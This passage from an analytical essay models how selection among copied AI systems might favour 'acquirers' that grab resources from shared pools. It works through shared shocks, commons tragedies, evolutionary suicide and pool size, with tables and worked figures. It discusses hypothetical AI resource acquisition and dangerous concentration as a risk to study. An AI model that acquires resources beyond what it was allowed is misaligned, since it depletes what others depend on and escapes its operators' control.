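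A recent simulation seems to point the other way, but it leaves out shared shocks. Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, let strategies for choosing between gambles compete in 10,000 simulated environments. With 15 strategies, one that valued gambles without bias usually did best if its users chose consistently. With 1,000 randomly generated strategies per environment, the winners tended to be risk-seeking, which Wu and Pulcu attribute to the winners tracking differences in expected value more precisely. The simulation scores each choice by its expected outcome, so no run of bad luck can hit a whole strategy at once. Under those conditions, Brennan and Lo would also expect the higher expected value to win.

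An optimality argument's prediction for a single agent depends on the agent's goal. An agent that wants the largest expected holdings takes the gamble every quarter. An agent that values each doubling of its holdings equally takes it 26% of the time if it can divide its money freely. This rule is known to investors as the Kelly criterion, and *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* points out that it suits only investors who value each doubling equally. Selection under shared shocks favours the 26% rule regardless of the agents' goals.

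To know which prediction applies to the bold type's share, one has to measure how strongly its copies' returns are correlated. Average returns can't settle this because they are 1.2 in both versions of the example. One quarter of data is also too little, because a bold type that starts at half of the population rises to 66% after a shared good quarter and falls to 28% after a shared bad one. A record of the type's total size over many quarters would show whether its long-run growth factor is 1.2 or 0.89 per quarter.

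The long-run decline is little reassurance to someone worried about a dangerous concentration of resources. Even with shared shocks, the bold type has a 35% to 45% chance of reaching ten times its starting size before it dwindles. If holdings need to be large only once to cause harm, this chance matters more than the growth factor of 0.89.

### More acquirers with less each

In the last case, acquirers do take over, but they damage what they live on. A hundred systems share the output of one pool of resources. If $h$ is the fraction of them that are acquirers, the output is $100 \times (1-0.8h)$, and each acquirer gets twice as much of it as each light user. A light user's portion is therefore

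$$\frac{1-0.8h}{1+h}.$$

| Acquirers' share | Total output | Light user's portion | Acquirer's portion | All acquirers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 0.84 | 1.67 | 16.7 |
| 50% | 60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 40.0 |
| 90% | 28 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 20 | – | 0.20 | 20.0 |

When acquirers make up 90% of the population, each gets 0.29, about a third of what a light user got when acquirers made up 10%. As the proportion of acquirers grows, their combined holdings rise until half of the systems acquire, then fall. A forecast that acquirers will grow from 50% to 90% of the population therefore implies that their combined holdings will fall by a third.

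Every system still gains by acquiring. If ten systems acquire and an eleventh joins them, its portion rises from 0.84 to 1.64. If 99 acquire and the last light user joins them, its portion rises from 0.10 to 0.20. Unlike the Hawk–Dove game, this case has no mixture in which the two types do equally well. If people copy systems at rates proportional to their portions and keep the total at 100, the ratio of acquirers to light users doubles every round, and acquirers go from 10% to over 90% in seven rounds.

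This is a tragedy of the commons, as the ecologist Garrett Hardin called such situations in 1968. His example was herders on a shared pasture. Each herder gains from adding another animal, but all of them share the harm from overgrazing, so together they ruin the pasture although none of them wants to. Evolution can produce the same outcome without anyone weighing gains against harms. Biologists call it *evolutionary suicide* when selection favours a trait that leaves the whole population unable to survive.

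The example becomes a case of evolutionary suicide if a system needs a portion of at least 0.25 to keep running. Every system has a portion of 1 before the first acquirer appears. Light users fall below 0.25 once acquirers make up more than about 71% of the population. If operators replace these light users with copies of acquirers, all 100 systems become acquirers, each gets 0.20, and none can run.

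Experiments with yeast suggest that acquirers affect real pools in different ways. Some yeast cells secrete an enzyme that breaks sucrose down into sugars they can use, and others eat these sugars without making the enzyme. According to Technology Networks' *Cheaters Lessen Colony Survival Under Stress in Yeast Experiment*, researchers at MIT found that a colony can survive with a high proportion of such cheaters, but withstands a sudden shock less well than one made up only of producers. Counting cells in calm conditions could therefore miss the damage. The Scientist's *Cheating yeast help group* reports instead that yeast grew fastest and became most numerous when producers and cheaters lived together. The assumption that acquirers shrink the pool thus needs evidence in each case. If the output stayed at 100 whatever the acquirers did, each acquirer would get 1.05 at a share of 90%, slightly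 more than anyone got when nobody acquired.

### A separate pool for every pair

The number of systems that share a pool can reverse the result. Suppose the 100 systems are divided into 50 pairs, each with its own pool that follows the same rule. Two light users get 1 each. In a mixed pair, the acquirer gets 0.80 and the light user 0.40. Two acquirers get 0.20 each. A system that starts to acquire is now worse off, because it bears half of the damage it causes. Its payoff falls from 1 to 0.80 if its partner is a light user, and from 0.40 to 0.20 if its partner is an acquirer. With these numbers, at least six systems must share a pool for acquiring to benefit a system whatever the others do.

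Selection within a mixed pair would still favour the acquirer, which gets twice as much as its partner. Selection across many randomly formed pairs favours light users, whose average portion is 0.20 higher than that of acquirers, whatever share of the population acquirers make up. The same reversal occurred with the two companies, but this time an optimality argument agrees with the population-level result, and the comparison within a group is misleading.

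The simulation by Willis and colleagues fits this pattern, since selfish instructions spread much further when 64 users shared a stock than when four did. But its users could copy anyone in the population, and selfish instructions might have done better if users had copied only within their own group of four.

When all 100 systems share one pool, an optimality argument and a selection argument both predict more acquirers. But the optimal choice depends on who is choosing. Acquiring is always best for a single system, but a company that sets one policy for all 100 copies and wants as much output as possible does best if none of them acquires, which yields 100 instead of 20. The same is true for a single agent that controls all the copies. An argument that treats a fleet as one capable agent should therefore not base its conclusion on the incentives of one copy.

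If the share of acquirers rose from 10% to 90%, a count of acquirers would show only their success. A researcher would also have to measure the pool's total output and how much each system gets from it. To find out whether systems are choosing to acquire or selection is spreading the trait, the researcher could run the pool twice, once with a fixed set of systems that can change their behaviour and once with frozen policies that people copy according to how much each one gets. Varying the starting share of acquirers in both runs would show how much each additional acquirer reduces the pool's total output.
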